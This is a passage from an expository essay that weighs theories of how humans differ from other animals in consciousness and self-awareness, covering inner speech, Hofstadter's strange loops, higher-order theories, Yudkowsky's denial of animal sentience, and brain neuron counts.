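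The scans may also misrepresent ordinary inner speech, because most studies ask people to speak silently on cue. *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand* (Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues, 2016) compared inner speech on cue with inner speech that arose by itself. Five people in a scanner noted what was in their minds whenever they heard a beep. Of 180 such moments, 52 included inner speech. When they spoke silently on cue, a speech-production region became more active and an auditory region less active. In spontaneous inner speech, the auditory region became more active and the production region showed no clear change. The sample was very small, but the result fits poorly with a model that starts with speech production. A later meta-analysis, *Bridging phenomenology and neural mechanisms of inner speech* (Pratts, Pobric and Yao, 2023), also concludes that not all forms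 of inner speech can be described as speech aloud that stops short.

Blocking inner speech is a better test of cause. Aubinet and colleagues describe an experiment in which people repeated "a-b-c" aloud during a memory task, which makes it hard to talk silently to oneself. They were less likely to notice their minds wandering. When written words made inner speech easier, they noticed it more often. But the repetition may have reduced the wandering itself, leaving less to notice.

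People with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, provide another kind of evidence. Aubinet and colleagues review one study in which patients who were worse at silently judging whether words rhyme were also worse at assessing their own performance in sorting tasks. In another, patients who failed to correct their own naming errors tended to have trouble understanding language but not producing it. Skipper's model would more naturally predict trouble with production, though patients must understand what they have said to correct it. Training in metacognition can also improve language recovery, so language and metacognition may influence each other.

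Another possibility is that brain damage impairs a more general ability to combine information, which both processing sentences and self-awareness require. Aubinet and colleagues consider this plausible but doubt that it explains everything, because telling speech sounds apart also requires the brain to combine a great deal of information, yet it continues in people who are unconscious. They conclude that researchers still need to separate the role of language from the role of combining information in general.

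In *The intimacy of psychedelics language and consciousness* (Skipper, Fejer and colleagues, 2024), Skipper discusses patients with aphasia who report that they lost the story they told themselves about who they were and felt more connected to the world. If they remember correctly, their experience continued when the inner story stopped, as the moderate view predicts. However, patients can report this only after recovering enough language to describe it.

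Language also affects the lower level of awareness. Aubinet and colleagues describe experiments in which a flashing image shown to one eye hid an object shown to the other. People were more likely to detect the object when they heard its name, and less likely when they heard a wrong one. A human's ordinary seeing may therefore differ somewhat from a monkey's, and comparing language to a new storey on an old house is too simple. The experiments do not suggest that seeing needs words, since people often detected the objects without hearing a name.

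### Whether a thought about a thought needs a sentence

In *Thinking without Words*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2003) accepted that animals and infants think about the world and can even reason about causes in a simple way. He claimed that they cannot think about thoughts, because this requires language. To ask whether a thought is true, or what follows from it, a person has to hold it in mind as an object, and Bermúdez argued that this is possible only if something carries the thought. The carrier must be accessible to consciousness and make the thought's structure clear enough for the thinker to see how it bears on other thoughts.

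Bermúdez considered three possible carriers for the thoughts that people consciously examine. Mental pictures and maps can be conscious, but they do not display the logical structure of a thought. A picture of a wet road could mean either "the road is wet" or "it has been raining", and no picture can show "if it rains, the road gets wet". The brain may also use a language of thought, an internal code structured like sentences, but people have no conscious access to it. Bermúdez concluded that the carriers must be sentences of a natural language, such as English or a sign language. On this view, an animal without language might recognise what another animal wants or can see, but it could not consider whether a belief, its own or another's, is mistaken.

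The philosopher Robert Lurz (2007) replied in *In Defense of Wordless Thoughts about Thoughts* that Bermúdez's argument rests on an implausible empirical assumption and so cannot rule out in advance what experiments on animals might find. The requirement that the carrier be conscious is open to doubt. People often realise, without noticing any sentence in their minds, that a friend believes they have already left. If an unconscious code can carry a thought about a road, Bermúdez needs to explain why it could not carry a thought about a thought.

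Rolls (2020), in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness*, suggests how a brain might think about its own thoughts without words. When a plan with several steps fails, the brain must represent those steps to work out which one was at fault. Rolls thinks this requires syntax (rules for combining symbols) but not a natural language. His proposal shows that wordless thoughts about thoughts could be useful, but not that any animal has them.

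Bermúdez's argument is more convincing for some kinds of reflection than for others. To think "I am exaggerating this pain", a person must compare one judgment with another, and putting a judgment into a sentence makes that much easier. But knowing that one is in pain does not seem to involve inspecting the structure of a thought. So language may be necessary, or nearly so, for criticising one's own thoughts, while a simpler awareness of one's own states could exist without it. In *Talking to Ourselves*, Munroe makes a similarly limited claim, that inner speech is necessary for thinking with concepts only in certain cases.

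Max Bennett and Peter Hacker take a stronger position, summarised in the clinical review *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* (2025). They hold that a creature needs language to form abstract concepts, including the concept of a self, and that other animals therefore cannot be aware of themselves in this sense. Churchland's complaint applies here because the argument assumes that such concepts can come only from language, which is the point in dispute.

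### Stories told to oneself

Sentences can also connect thoughts over time. In *Bridging consciousness to our narrative brain*, Benítez-Burraco and Ferretti (2025) propose that human consciousness consists largely of telling stories to oneself. They define a narrative as a mental representation that links events by time and cause, according to the goals of one or more characters. To form one, a person must understand other minds, combine ideas from different areas of knowledge, and imagine other times and places. The last of these abilities depends on episodic memory, the memory of events in one's own life.

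Benítez-Burraco and Ferretti think people can form simple narratives without language, and they accept that other animals may have a corresponding "proto-narrative" consciousness. A dog, for example, might remember eating a biscuit and then feeling pain. Language adds tenses to place the events in time and pronouns to track who did what, and other people contribute their own stories. The result is narrative consciousness, which they regard as a human innovation. They describe it as mostly non-phenomenal, so their proposal is more about how people understand their lives than about what pain feels like.

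They also offer an account of how it evolved. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, human groups came to favour less aggressive individuals, much as breeders have done with domestic animals. Gentler people cooperated in larger groups, talked more and shared more stories. The same process may have improved episodic memory and the ability to combine ideas. Better language then allowed people to tell themselves more complex stories, which gave them more to talk about, so language and consciousness kept strengthening each other.

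The clinical evidence for this is suggestive but has other explanations. Benítez-Burraco and Ferretti cite research in which poor episodic memory helped explain the loss of awareness in people with mild cognitive impairment. But someone who forgets losing their keys will underestimate how forgetful they have become, whether or not consciousness consists of stories.

A theory in which every part strengthens the others is hard to refute, because almost any correlation between language, stories and self-awareness will fit it. Deriving separate predictions from its parts makes it easier to test. People with severe amnesia, who cannot recall events from their own lives, should have trouble reflecting on their thoughts as well as on their past. If they could examine their present thoughts as well as anyone else, episodic memory would matter less than the theory claims. Practice in storytelling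 should also make children more aware of their own minds than equal practice in describing pictures. The evolutionary account would be less plausible if signs of storytelling appeared long before any sign that humans had become less aggressive.

Benítez-Burraco and Ferretti extend the idea to AI. They expect language models to tell better stories if they have something like episodic memory, and they suggest that an AI with a model of the human narrative brain could develop human-like consciousness even without direct phenomenal experience. Better stories would support the first claim but not the second. Even if both claims are true, such a system might keep a coherent account of its own past without feeling anything.

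### Peper's case for sensory images

Abraham Peper, a biomedical engineer, thinks all of these theories overstate the role of words. In *A general theory of consciousness II* (2022), he argues that the brain's thinking is unconscious and that people, like animals, become conscious of it through sensory images. These images can come from any sense, including the sense of the body. Words are symbols that refer to such images. When someone hears "it smells of autumn", the word "autumn" recalls smells from that person's past, and the person becomes conscious of those smells. Peper points to visual thinkers such as Einstein, who described the elements of his thought as visual and, in some cases, muscular.

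Peper also thinks words are a poor means of thinking. The brain does many things at once, but speech has to put them into a single sequence and loses much of the detail. Talking to oneself therefore adds no information and can confuse a thought that was clearer as an image. Like Vygotsky, Peper traces the inner voice to childhood, but he thinks the child invents a person to listen to it, as it might pretend that a teddy bear is alive. He says adults mistake this imaginary person for their real self. He suggests finding ways to stop children from switching to verbal thinking as they learn to speak.

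Peper is probably right that much conscious thought does not consist of sentences, but his argument that inner speech is useless assumes that a less detailed version of a thought cannot help. Maps are useful partly because they leave out most of a landscape. An inner sentence such as "I'm angry because I'm tired" also leaves out most of what is happening in the brain, but it picks out a connection that the person may otherwise miss. The experiment by Whitford and colleagues also weakens Peper's contrast between words and sensory images, because if people hear their silent words, those words are sensory images too.

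One of Peper's own examples gives some support to the view he opposes. He says that an animal may look at a tree and be conscious of it, but that humans usually become fully conscious of the tree only when they put a thought about seeing it into words. Peper regards this as a bad habit. But a thought about seeing a tree is a higher-order thought, and here words bring it to mind. His objection is therefore strongest against the claim that language makes experience conscious, which supporters of the moderate view do not make.

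### Predictions

All versions of this view imply that many animals have experiences, so evidence that monkeys see consciously does not count against any of them. They differ on self-awareness. Edelman expected chimpanzees to have some self-awareness because they use symbols. Bermúdez would expect that even the cleverest chimpanzee could not consider whether one of its beliefs was false. To refute him, experimenters would have to show that an animal treats its own belief as something that could be wrong, and rule out simpler explanations, so hesitation over a hard choice would not be enough.

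This view predicts that children become aware of their own thoughts after they learn the language this awareness depends on. For Bermúdez, the important step is learning sentences that can contain a thought, such as "I thought it was a dog". For Skipper and Vygotsky, it should also matter how far children's speech has developed into inner speech. The prediction fails if children can clearly reflect on their own mistakes before they have any of this language. It gains only modest support if the two develop together, because growing memory and intelligence could produce the same pattern.

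The versions differ most in what they imply about adults. Skipper holds that inner speech both generates and sustains self-awareness, so self-awareness should weaken when inner speech stops. Studying people who report little or no inner speech is an obvious way to test this. In Vygotsky's theory, a person could keep habits of self-control that began in conversation, even if the words later disappeared. Somebody who had never learned any language would be a harder case for Bermúdez. In his view, such a person could feel a toothache, remember the last one and avoid hard food, but could not wonder whether they were overreacting to the pain.

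## The view that self-reference made the difference

Someone who thinks "I always make excuses for her" has represented a habit of their own mind, and may make fewer excuses afterwards. Skipper attributes thoughts like this to inner speech. Other writers attribute them to the mind's ability to represent itself, and regard words as only one way of doing so. Some of these writers think self-awareness depends on this ability, and others think all experience does.

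### Feedback with and without a self

Feedback alone cannot explain what is special about humans, because many animals have it. When the dog looks for its soft food, areas near the front of its brain keep the goal active and send signals back to visual areas, which then respond more strongly to the right shape. What the dog sees can in turn change the goal. Edelman's reentry also runs in both directions. But these signals concern food, shapes and movements, and no part of the circuit has to represent the fact that the dog is looking.

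A self-referring loop needs a part that stands for the system itself or one of its states. For example, an adult with a sore tooth thinks, "I'm making this worse by worrying", calms down, and then has less worry to notice.

Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* describes a webcam pointed at the screen that shows its picture. The screen fills with a corridor of smaller screens, and twisting the camera turns the corridor into a spiral. Two facing mirrors do something similar. Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness* explains that such a loop only depicts itself physically, whereas the loop Douglas Hofstadter has in mind refers to itself with a symbol.

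### Hofstadter's symbol for "I"

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, proposed this explanation of the self in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He restated it in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) because he felt readers had missed the point. His argument begins with symbols, patterns in the brain that stand for things such as dogs, tables and heat. Congdon's *Book Review I Am a Strange Loop* (2025) explains that simple creatures need only a few symbols. Hofstadter doubted that a mosquito has any. According to *A Tiny and Swattable Mind* in Open Letters Monthly, he thought its behaviour made sense without anything that "deserves the name 'symbol'".

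Humans went further because their categories became "arbitrarily extensible", a phrase that *i am not a strange loop* quotes from the book. Their concepts could also nest inside one another. A person who has the concepts of a tooth and a pain can form those of a toothache, a dentist, and a fear of dentists. Hofstadter thought that a symbol for the creature itself was bound to appear in such an open repertoire. Numéro Cinq (2010) quotes him as saying that an "I" would arise "inevitably".

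This symbol grows through use. A person acts, sees what happens, revises their idea of themselves, and acts again with that revised idea. The symbols involved stand for things like hope and jealousy, never for neurons, so the "I" seems to make everything happen. Hofstadter considered that an illusion, because the "I" is only shorthand for a vast number of tiny events in the brain. In a review that shares the book's title, *I Am a Strange Loop*, Landsman (2007) replies that temperature is also a collective effect of tiny events, and that calling such effects illusory explains nothing.

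### Gödel's sentence

Hofstadter called the self a strange loop, which he defined as a "level-crossing feedback loop". Closer to Truth's *Hofstadter's strange loops* describes it as a series of steps that each seem to lead up a hierarchy but together return to the start. He modeled the idea on a proof that the mathematician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel studied the system of *Principia Mathematica*, a set of symbols and rules for proving mathematical statements, including ones about whole numbers. He gave every formula a code number, which turned facts about which formulas have proofs into facts about numbers. The system could therefore describe its own proofs.

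Gödel also needed a sentence about itself. Writing a sentence's own code number into it would make the sentence longer and change the code, so he started instead from a formula with a blank. In English it would read, "Take formula number __ and put that number in its blank; the result has no proof." If this formula has the code number *f*, putting *f* in the blank produces a sentence about the result of putting *f* in the blank of formula *f*. That result is the sentence itself, so in effect it means "I have no proof." If the system could prove the sentence, it could also check that a proof existed, and would contradict itself. So if the system is consistent, the sentence has no proof and is therefore true.

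The analogy helps Hofstadter in two ways. Nobody designed arithmetic to refer to itself, but it can do so once it is rich enough (arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is too weak). A brain could likewise have evolved flexible concepts for other purposes and gained a concept of itself as a by-product. The proof also shows that self-reference can occur without an inner viewer or an endless series of pictures within pictures.

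But Gödel's sentence refers to itself and is not conscious, as Physics World points out. It also never changes and has no effect on the system that contains it, whereas a person's idea of themselves affects what they do next. Landsman adds that the proof's highest-level statements are about the lowest level, the formal system itself, while in Hofstadter's account of the brain, symbols represent other symbols and not the neurons underneath. Neuroscientists' papers do describe the lowest level, yet nobody thinks such papers create consciousness. This difference matters less than it seems, because self-awareness is awareness of thoughts and feelings, and people had it long before they knew about neurons. Still, the proof supports only the claim that rich systems can represent themselves, and gives no reason to think that doing so feels like anything.

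Physics World also objects that Hofstadter combined the idea that humans can form concepts of anything with the idea that they can form a concept of themselves. The first ability includes the second, but a mind with the second may be able to think about little besides itself. Most conscious thought is not about oneself, so the ability to think about anything may be the more important human advance. That would bring Hofstadter close to the view that intelligence made the difference.

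### Soul sizes

Hofstadter used the word "soul" for the self, without any religious meaning, and thought souls came in different sizes. He jokingly proposed a unit, the huneker, named after the critic James Huneker, who had warned "small-souled men" not to attempt one of Chopin's études. On Hofstadter's scale, a mosquito has a tiny fraction of a huneker, an average adult has 100, and Mahatma Gandhi might have had 200. He thought children had smaller souls than adults, and that a dog's soul was "considerably" smaller than a human's.

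Hofstadter was less clear about whether animals differ from humans only in degree. Physics World quotes him describing a "huge and fundamental breach" between humans and all other species, but also calling it "received dogma" that animals have no souls. Both statements can be true if animals have simple self-symbols and the human repertoire grew enormously once it became open-ended. His scale of souls has a worse problem. His evidence for large souls includes the humanitarian Albert Schweitzer's sympathy for insects and love of Bach's organ music. These traits may be admirable, but they don't measure how richly someone represents themselves, let alone how much they feel.

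Hofstadter also applied his theory to his wife, Carol, who died of a brain tumour before she was 43. He reasoned that if a self is a pattern, people who knew her well still carry a coarse copy of hers, and with it some of her consciousness. This is a good test of the theory, because people often represent the feelings of someone they love. But a detailed idea of another person's toothache does not hurt, or not in the same way. Hofstadter could reply that the copy is too coarse, but he would then need to explain how detailed a self-symbol has to be before anyone feels anything.

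Landsman notes that the book refers to no serious laboratory experiments. Hofstadter considered the physical structure of the brain irrelevant, much as the chemistry of air is irrelevant to music. This makes it hard to tell when the loop first appeared, or which living animals have it.

### Noack's reversal in the cortex

Raymond Noack has proposed an anatomical answer, the frontal feedback model. He suggests that in other animals, information in the highest regions of the cortex flows mainly from back to front, from areas that store what the animal has seen and heard to areas that organise action. During human evolution, the prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead, expanded greatly relative to the sensory regions at the back. In his model, once the ratio between them passed a threshold, the main direction of flow reversed and the frontal areas began to drive those at the back.

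Routines that once organised movement could now call up stored memories and rearrange them. A person might picture next week's dentist visit by combining a memory of the waiting room with a new question to ask. Because the routines are for action, the scenes they produce contain somebody who acts. According to Noack, this agent is the self, and it also appears as the perceiver when a person looks at the world.

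Noack supports the model with mathematical simulations of how areas of the cortex interact, and with brain scans of people at rest. Simulations can show that a gradual change in size might cause a sudden change in the direction of flow. Scans show that a resting brain stays busy, and people at rest often think about their past and future. But evidence from living humans cannot show that a reversal took place in their ancestors. For that, researchers would have to measure the direction of flow in resting humans and apes by the same method and find a difference. The difference would be in the balance between the two directions, since monkeys can direct their attention at will, which already requires their frontal areas to influence their visual areas.

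Even if Noack is right about the anatomy, someone who imagines themselves as a character in a scene is not necessarily aware of their own mind. They can picture themselves in the dentist's chair without noticing that they are picturing it.

### Higher-order theories

Higher-order theories are more precise about which mental states are conscious. The philosopher David Rosenthal starts from the idea that a mental state is not conscious if the person is in no way aware of being in it. He concludes that a pain is conscious only if the person has a thought that they are in pain. This thought must seem immediate, so working out from an X-ray that one's tooth must hurt does not count. The thought is usually unconscious itself. Otherwise it would need a further thought to make it conscious, and so on without end. When someone deliberately examines their pain, they also have a thought about that thought.

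Rosenthal's theory requires self-representation but not a loop, because the thought about the pain need not change the pain. Peter Carruthers once defended a version in which a conscious state did not require an actual thought about it, only that the state be available to a part of the mind that could form such thoughts. Few animals seemed to have such a part, so Carruthers concluded that most have no experiences, though he has since changed his mind.

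Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown applied the approach to emotions. When an animal meets a snake, circuits deep in its brain make it freeze and make its heart beat faster. They hold that the feeling of fear arises when networks in the cortex represent what is happening, including that it is happening to oneself. In their view, the deeper circuits do not themselves produce the feeling.

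None of these theories makes language necessary for all experience. Rosenthal allows that a creature without words might have a very simple form of the thought "I am in pain." Carruthers linked conscious thinking to inner speech, but he held that conscious sensation requires the ability to think about mental states, which need not involve speech. For LeDoux and Brown, language shapes emotions, since a person with a word for dread may feel something more specific than a person without one. The strictest combination is Rosenthal's theory with Bermúdez's claim that thoughts about thoughts need sentences. Even that would not settle whether a dog feels pain, because "I am in pain" is a thought about a sensation, not about another thought. Dennett nevertheless challenged Rosenthal to show that animals without speech have genuine higher-order thoughts.

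### Yudkowsky on pigs and newborns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, accepts that such a theory denies experience to most animals. In a Facebook debate about pigs, quoted in the essay *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, he wrote that "certain types of reflectivity are critical to being something it is like to be". He thought a pig's brain runs processes like those behind human emotions, but lacks the kind of self-awareness "that creates someone to listen to it".

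Yudkowsky thinks that self-awareness came before simple feelings in evolution, while most people assume the opposite. *I Really Don't Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky's Position on Consciousness* quotes a passage in which he says that once there is a "cognitively reflective, self-modely thing", even a very simple process added to it will feel like something, because there is then somebody for it to happen to.

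The same reasoning applies to babies. Yudkowsky said he would be "fairies-in-the-garden shocked" to find that newborns were sentient, though he strongly opposed hurting them, partly because it might harm the person they would become. He would not be much surprised to learn that "average children develop inner listeners at age six". According to Rival Voices' *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren't Conscious and I Know Why*, he still argued in 2023 that newborns are not conscious. In late 2025 he caused a stir by denying that chickens have experiences.

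Rival Voices explains Yudkowsky's view as equating phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness. That is not quite right in Block's sense of access. A pig can use what it sees to choose where to go, so it has access, but Yudkowsky denies that it feels anything. His requirement is closer to higher-order consciousness, and Rival Voices also classes his view as a higher-order theory.

Yudkowsky has published little of the reasoning behind his confidence. A defender, commenting on *I Really Don't Understand*, describes the method as listing everything people say about consciousness, including that redness seems impossible to describe, and looking for a process in the brain that would make them say it. Anyone who understood that process could then check whether a chicken has it. The defender says Yudkowsky has worked out many of its parts but has not named them, so nobody else can check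 them. The method may also find only what makes people talk about experience. The defender grants that a creature could be conscious without making such claims, so experience may not require all of the process behind them.

### Whether the requirement is too strict

The usual objection to these theories is that they deny experience to animals and infants who show every sign of it. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, reports that scientists now dispute consciousness in vertebrates and many invertebrates less than they once did. *Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* summarises some of the evidence for mammals. Mammals share with humans the brain circuits that produce emotions. They also have the connections between thalamus and cortex that humans need for consciousness, and these connections are more than 100 million years old. Drugs that are addictive to animals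 are often addictive to humans too.

Yudkowsky expected evidence like this and did not find it persuasive. "Emotions are just plain simpler than inner listeners," he wrote, so finding the circuits for sadness in a pig would not show that anyone was there to feel sad. This is consistent and a fair reply to the evidence about emotions, but it is weaker against the evidence about the thalamus and cortex. Damage to that system takes away experience in humans, which suggests that experience depends on something pigs also have. Rob Wiblin, who took part in the debate, asked why anyone should presume that animals lack the necessary part until somebody proves otherwise. Since nobody knows what causes consciousness, it seems more reasonable to be uncertain whether animals are conscious than to deny it.

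Others keep the theory but make the requirement easier to meet. In the comments on *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* (Bensinger, 2021), Brian Tomasik suggests that animals may reflect on their states in simpler ways that still count to some degree. Another commenter cites the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who argues that a brain needs a simplified model of its own attention to control it, much as it needs a model of the body to control the limbs. Graziano attributes consciousness to mammals, birds and reptiles, is undecided about octopuses, and doubts that fish or insects have it.

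Graziano adds that the content of the model matters. If a machine represented its attention as a moray eel darting about and could speak, it would claim to have an eel, not consciousness. He thinks people believe they have an inner experience because their brains represent attention as something subtle and non-physical. His account explains this belief more directly than it explains the experience.

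An easier requirement makes it harder to explain what is special about humans. If keeping track of one's own attention is enough, chickens may well be conscious, but self-representation no longer separates people from chickens. Requiring a full concept of oneself as a thinker would separate them, but that seems far too demanding for pain. The theory works best if a simple kind of self-representation explains experience and a richer kind explains human reflection. But then the simple kind needs separate evidence, and the richer kind may depend on language or intelligence after all.

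### Thoughts that are wrong about their target

Higher-order theories face a further problem because thoughts can be mistaken. Rosenthal discusses dental patients who report pain although their nerve is dead or anaesthetised. They mistake their fear and the vibration of the drill for pain. When the dentist explains this, many feel only the fear and vibration. Before the explanation, the patient has the thought "I am in pain" but no ordinary pain for it to be about.

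Block argues that such cases leave the theory with two bad options. If the thought alone is enough for the patient to be in pain, the original sensation contributes nothing, and it is odd to call the theory an account of what makes sensations conscious. If the thought is not enough, two patients with exactly the same thoughts, for whom everything seems the same, could differ in whether they felt anything.

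Rosenthal accepts that the thought is enough. In his view, consciousness is a matter of how a person's mental life appears to them, and the frightened patient's mental life appears to contain pain. Brown goes further and says that the experience belongs to the higher-order representation itself. Both replies are consistent, and the dental case gives them some support, because correcting the patients' interpretation changes what they feel. But the patients really did feel fear and vibration, so the case does not show that a thought could produce pain without any sensation.

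It is also unclear why a thought about a state should make that state feel like anything. A thought about a stone does not make the stone conscious. Rosenthal can answer that a stone is not a mental state, and that thinking about the stone changes only how it appears to the thinker. This is fair, but a laptop also represents its own states, so supporters of the view still need to explain which representations make a state conscious.

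### Whether reflection is experience

Perhaps these theories mistake noticing an experience for having one. The philosopher David Pearce put this objection to Yudkowsky, using the example of blind panic. A person fleeing a fire in a crowded cinema does not stop to reflect, but the panic seems to get worse, not disappear. Dreamers also feel strong fear in nightmares while reflecting very little. In *What Am I?*, Blackmore raises a related doubt about Hofstadter. A strange loop makes sense of moments when people wonder about themselves, but the theory seems to imply that they are not conscious most of the time, and Hofstadter does not discuss this.

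Yudkowsky said he was not sure that people absorbed in an activity are conscious. He took seriously the idea that he himself was conscious "only during the moments I happen to wonder whether I am conscious", though he said this was not what he thought most likely. Rival Voices compares the idea to a refrigerator light that comes on only when someone opens the door. Anyone who looks finds the light on and may conclude that it never goes out.

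Memory gives a partial answer, since the frightened person can later describe the smoke and the terror in detail, so something registered at the time. *on the phenomenological shift known as stream entry*, an essay on meditation, describes three people whose usual sense of self dissolved while what they saw stayed the same or became more vivid. In a comment, another reader recalls waking up after several minutes of idle thought "without being aware of myself". Yudkowsky could reply that all these people formed their memories without experience and felt them only afterwards. No report can refute that, because every report comes after the event. But the same reply could defend any theory that says experience is rarer than it seems, so it does little to support this one.

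Panic is much less of a problem for Rosenthal, because the higher-order thoughts in his theory are brief and unconscious, and a person can have them without stopping to reflect. Losing one's usual sense of self is harder for him to explain, since these thoughts are about oneself. He could say that "I" in such a thought means only whoever is having the experience, and that people who lose their sense of their life story or of their body's boundaries can still think of themselves in that way.

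### Humphrey's loop of sensation

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey also explains experience by feedback, but his loop does not require a creature to think about its own mind. He argues that sensation began as a bodily response to stimulation, such as flinching from something sharp. Over time the response turned inward, and signals that once moved the body returned to the part of the brain that received the stimulus. Each round of signals affected the next, so the sensation lasted longer than the stimulus alone would have made it last. The dog's toothache could then be a lasting feeling with its own character, even if the dog never thinks "I am in pain".

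Humphrey limits this loop to mammals and birds. Nerves in a warm body conduct faster and recover sooner after firing, and a steady temperature keeps the circuits stable. A frog has only a single, older visual system, while a monkey also has a visual cortex. Humphrey thinks frogs see without experience, roughly as people with blindsight do. Faster nerves would make the loop easier to run, but they don't show that it exists or that running it feels like anything.

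Like Hofstadter, Humphrey thinks consciousness has to do with selves, but he expects it to be useful. An animal that feels its own pain or hunger can use those feelings to guess what another animal feels, which helps in a complicated social group. He also expects conscious creatures to seek out sensations for their own sake, as in play. If he is right, the feedback that produces experience is far older than humans, and some other change must have made humans aware of their own minds.

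### What would count against each account

The accounts disagree about what a brain has to represent, so different findings would count against them.

| Account | What the brain must represent | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | Itself, as one concept in an open-ended set | A creature with open-ended concepts and no idea of itself |
| Noack | Itself, as the one who acts in remembered and imagined scenes | The same main direction of flow in apes and humans |
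| Rosenthal | The mental state it is in | Experience that continues when someone cannot represent their own states at all |
| Yudkowsky | Itself, by a reflective process | Strong evidence that newborns feel pain |
| Humphrey | Stimulation of the body and its own response | Strong evidence of feeling in a cold-blooded animal |

Most of these accounts predict that a creature without language could be aware of its own mind if it had the right kind of self-representation. A person who grew up without language but could reflect on mistaken beliefs would be evidence for them over Bermúdez's account. They also predict that an animal that solved hard problems but could not represent its own states would lack higher-order consciousness, and for Rosenthal and Yudkowsky it would feel nothing. Experiments on metacognition are directly relevant to this second prediction.

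Children's awareness of their own minds should develop more closely in step with their self-representation than with their vocabulary. Hofstadter expected the self-symbol to be absent in infants and to develop gradually. If Yudkowsky's guess about age six is right, the way children represent themselves should change markedly at about that age, long after they have learned to talk.

AI models make it possible to separate self-representation from biology. Yudkowsky once wrote that neither chickens nor GPT-3, an early language model, was sentient. *Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* describes him as concerned about later language models but still not about chickens, which makes sense if reflection is what matters. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues report that the largest models can observe and control their own attention to some extent, and propose a test of whether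 such models' self-reports are true. A model that passed would represent some of its own states accurately, and Rosenthal, Graziano and Yudkowsky would each have to say whether they mean that kind of self-representation.

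## The view that intelligence alone accounts for it

On this view, intelligence lets an adult with a toothache think "I'm making this worse by worrying", just as it lets them book a dentist. A human brain can hold and combine more information than a dog's, and it uses some of the extra capacity for self-reflection and some for language. Neither required a special faculty. Darwin similarly suspected that self-consciousness was an incidental result of other advanced abilities.

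Some supporters also claim that intelligence makes experience richer, so that more intelligent creatures have more detailed feelings. Evidence that intelligence produced self-reflection would not show this. Most of the research supporters can cite measures only what animals can do, so it addresses neither claim.

### An enlarged primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count brain cells by breaking tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) gives an average of 86 billion neurons for adult men. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and 69 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement.

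To find out whether this number is unusual, she compared brain mass (M) with the number of neurons (N) across species. She found that M ∝ Nᵃ, where a is about 1.55 in rodents and 1.06 in other primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times heavier, because its neurons are also larger, but a primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times heavier. A rodent brain of 1.5 kilograms would have about 12 billion neurons, and a primate brain of that mass would have 93 billion. The human figure is within about 7 percent of the primate prediction, which is impressive because she left humans out when she worked out the rule.

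The rule also explains why brain size can be misleading. A capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain, while a capuchin monkey's weighs 52 grams. But the monkey has more than twice as many neurons and behaves far more flexibly.

Elephants are a harder case. Herculano-Houzel predicted in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) that humans have more neurons than any other animal. But in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human average. Of these, 251 billion were in the cerebellum, so the elephant's cortex must have far fewer neurons than a human's. Supporters can reasonably reply that neurons in the cortex matter most for intelligence, but then they can no longer rely on the total number of neurons.

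The human neuron count is also uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) gives a possible range of 61 to 99 billion. At the low end, humans would have about a third fewer neurons than the primate rule predicts, but still twice as many as Herculano-Houzel estimates for chimpanzees.

The brain may not have grown evenly, either. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements in which the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30 percent of the human neocortex (most of the cerebral cortex) but only 17 percent of the chimpanzee's. Herculano-Houzel says that modern measurements have overturned the idea that the human prefrontal cortex is unusually large. If the older figures are right, the prefrontal cortex grew disproportionately rather than just enlarging with the rest of the brain, which would fit Noack's theory better.

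Herculano-Houzel suggests that mental ability may rise much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and may jump when the number passes some threshold. Her claim is about cognition, and she does not say that more neurons bring more experience.

### Capacity without a new faculty

The psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that humans simply have more information capacity than other animals, meaning that their brains can store more information and pass more of it between systems in a given time. They reject what they call "silver bullet" theories, which trace human thought to a single special ability such as grammar or understanding other minds.

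Their evidence includes tasks that seem to need no special ability. In one, an animal finds food by choosing the odd object out of three. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, but six-year-old children took 96. The objects are arbitrary, so an instinct for grammar or social life would not obviously help. But six-year-olds can tell themselves to "pick the odd one", so language might still explain the difference. A test in which the subject taps locations in the order shown is harder to put into words. Baboons reliably beat chance only with sequences of three or four locations, while humans did so with up to six.

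Cantlon and Piantadosi think a small increase in capacity can make a new kind of thought possible. A creature that can hold only three items in mind cannot discover that ABAB repeats AB, because the repetition is complete only at the fourth item. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also needs four items. A learner with room for only three could see many examples and never find the rule.

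The theory of computation has a similar result. If a machine's working memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input, it can recognise only patterns that require a fixed number of memory states. It cannot check whether a string of a's of any length is followed by exactly as many b's, because it would have to keep count. A machine whose memory grows in proportion to log n can do this. This result shows that a difference in quantity can become a difference in kind, but not that this happened in human evolution.

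The closest link to self-reflection comes from false-belief tasks, in which a child has to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite research on children aged three to five in which the ability to combine several relations explained 80 percent of the age-related variation in performance. Understanding that a belief is mistaken may therefore depend on keeping the belief, the believer and the facts in mind together.

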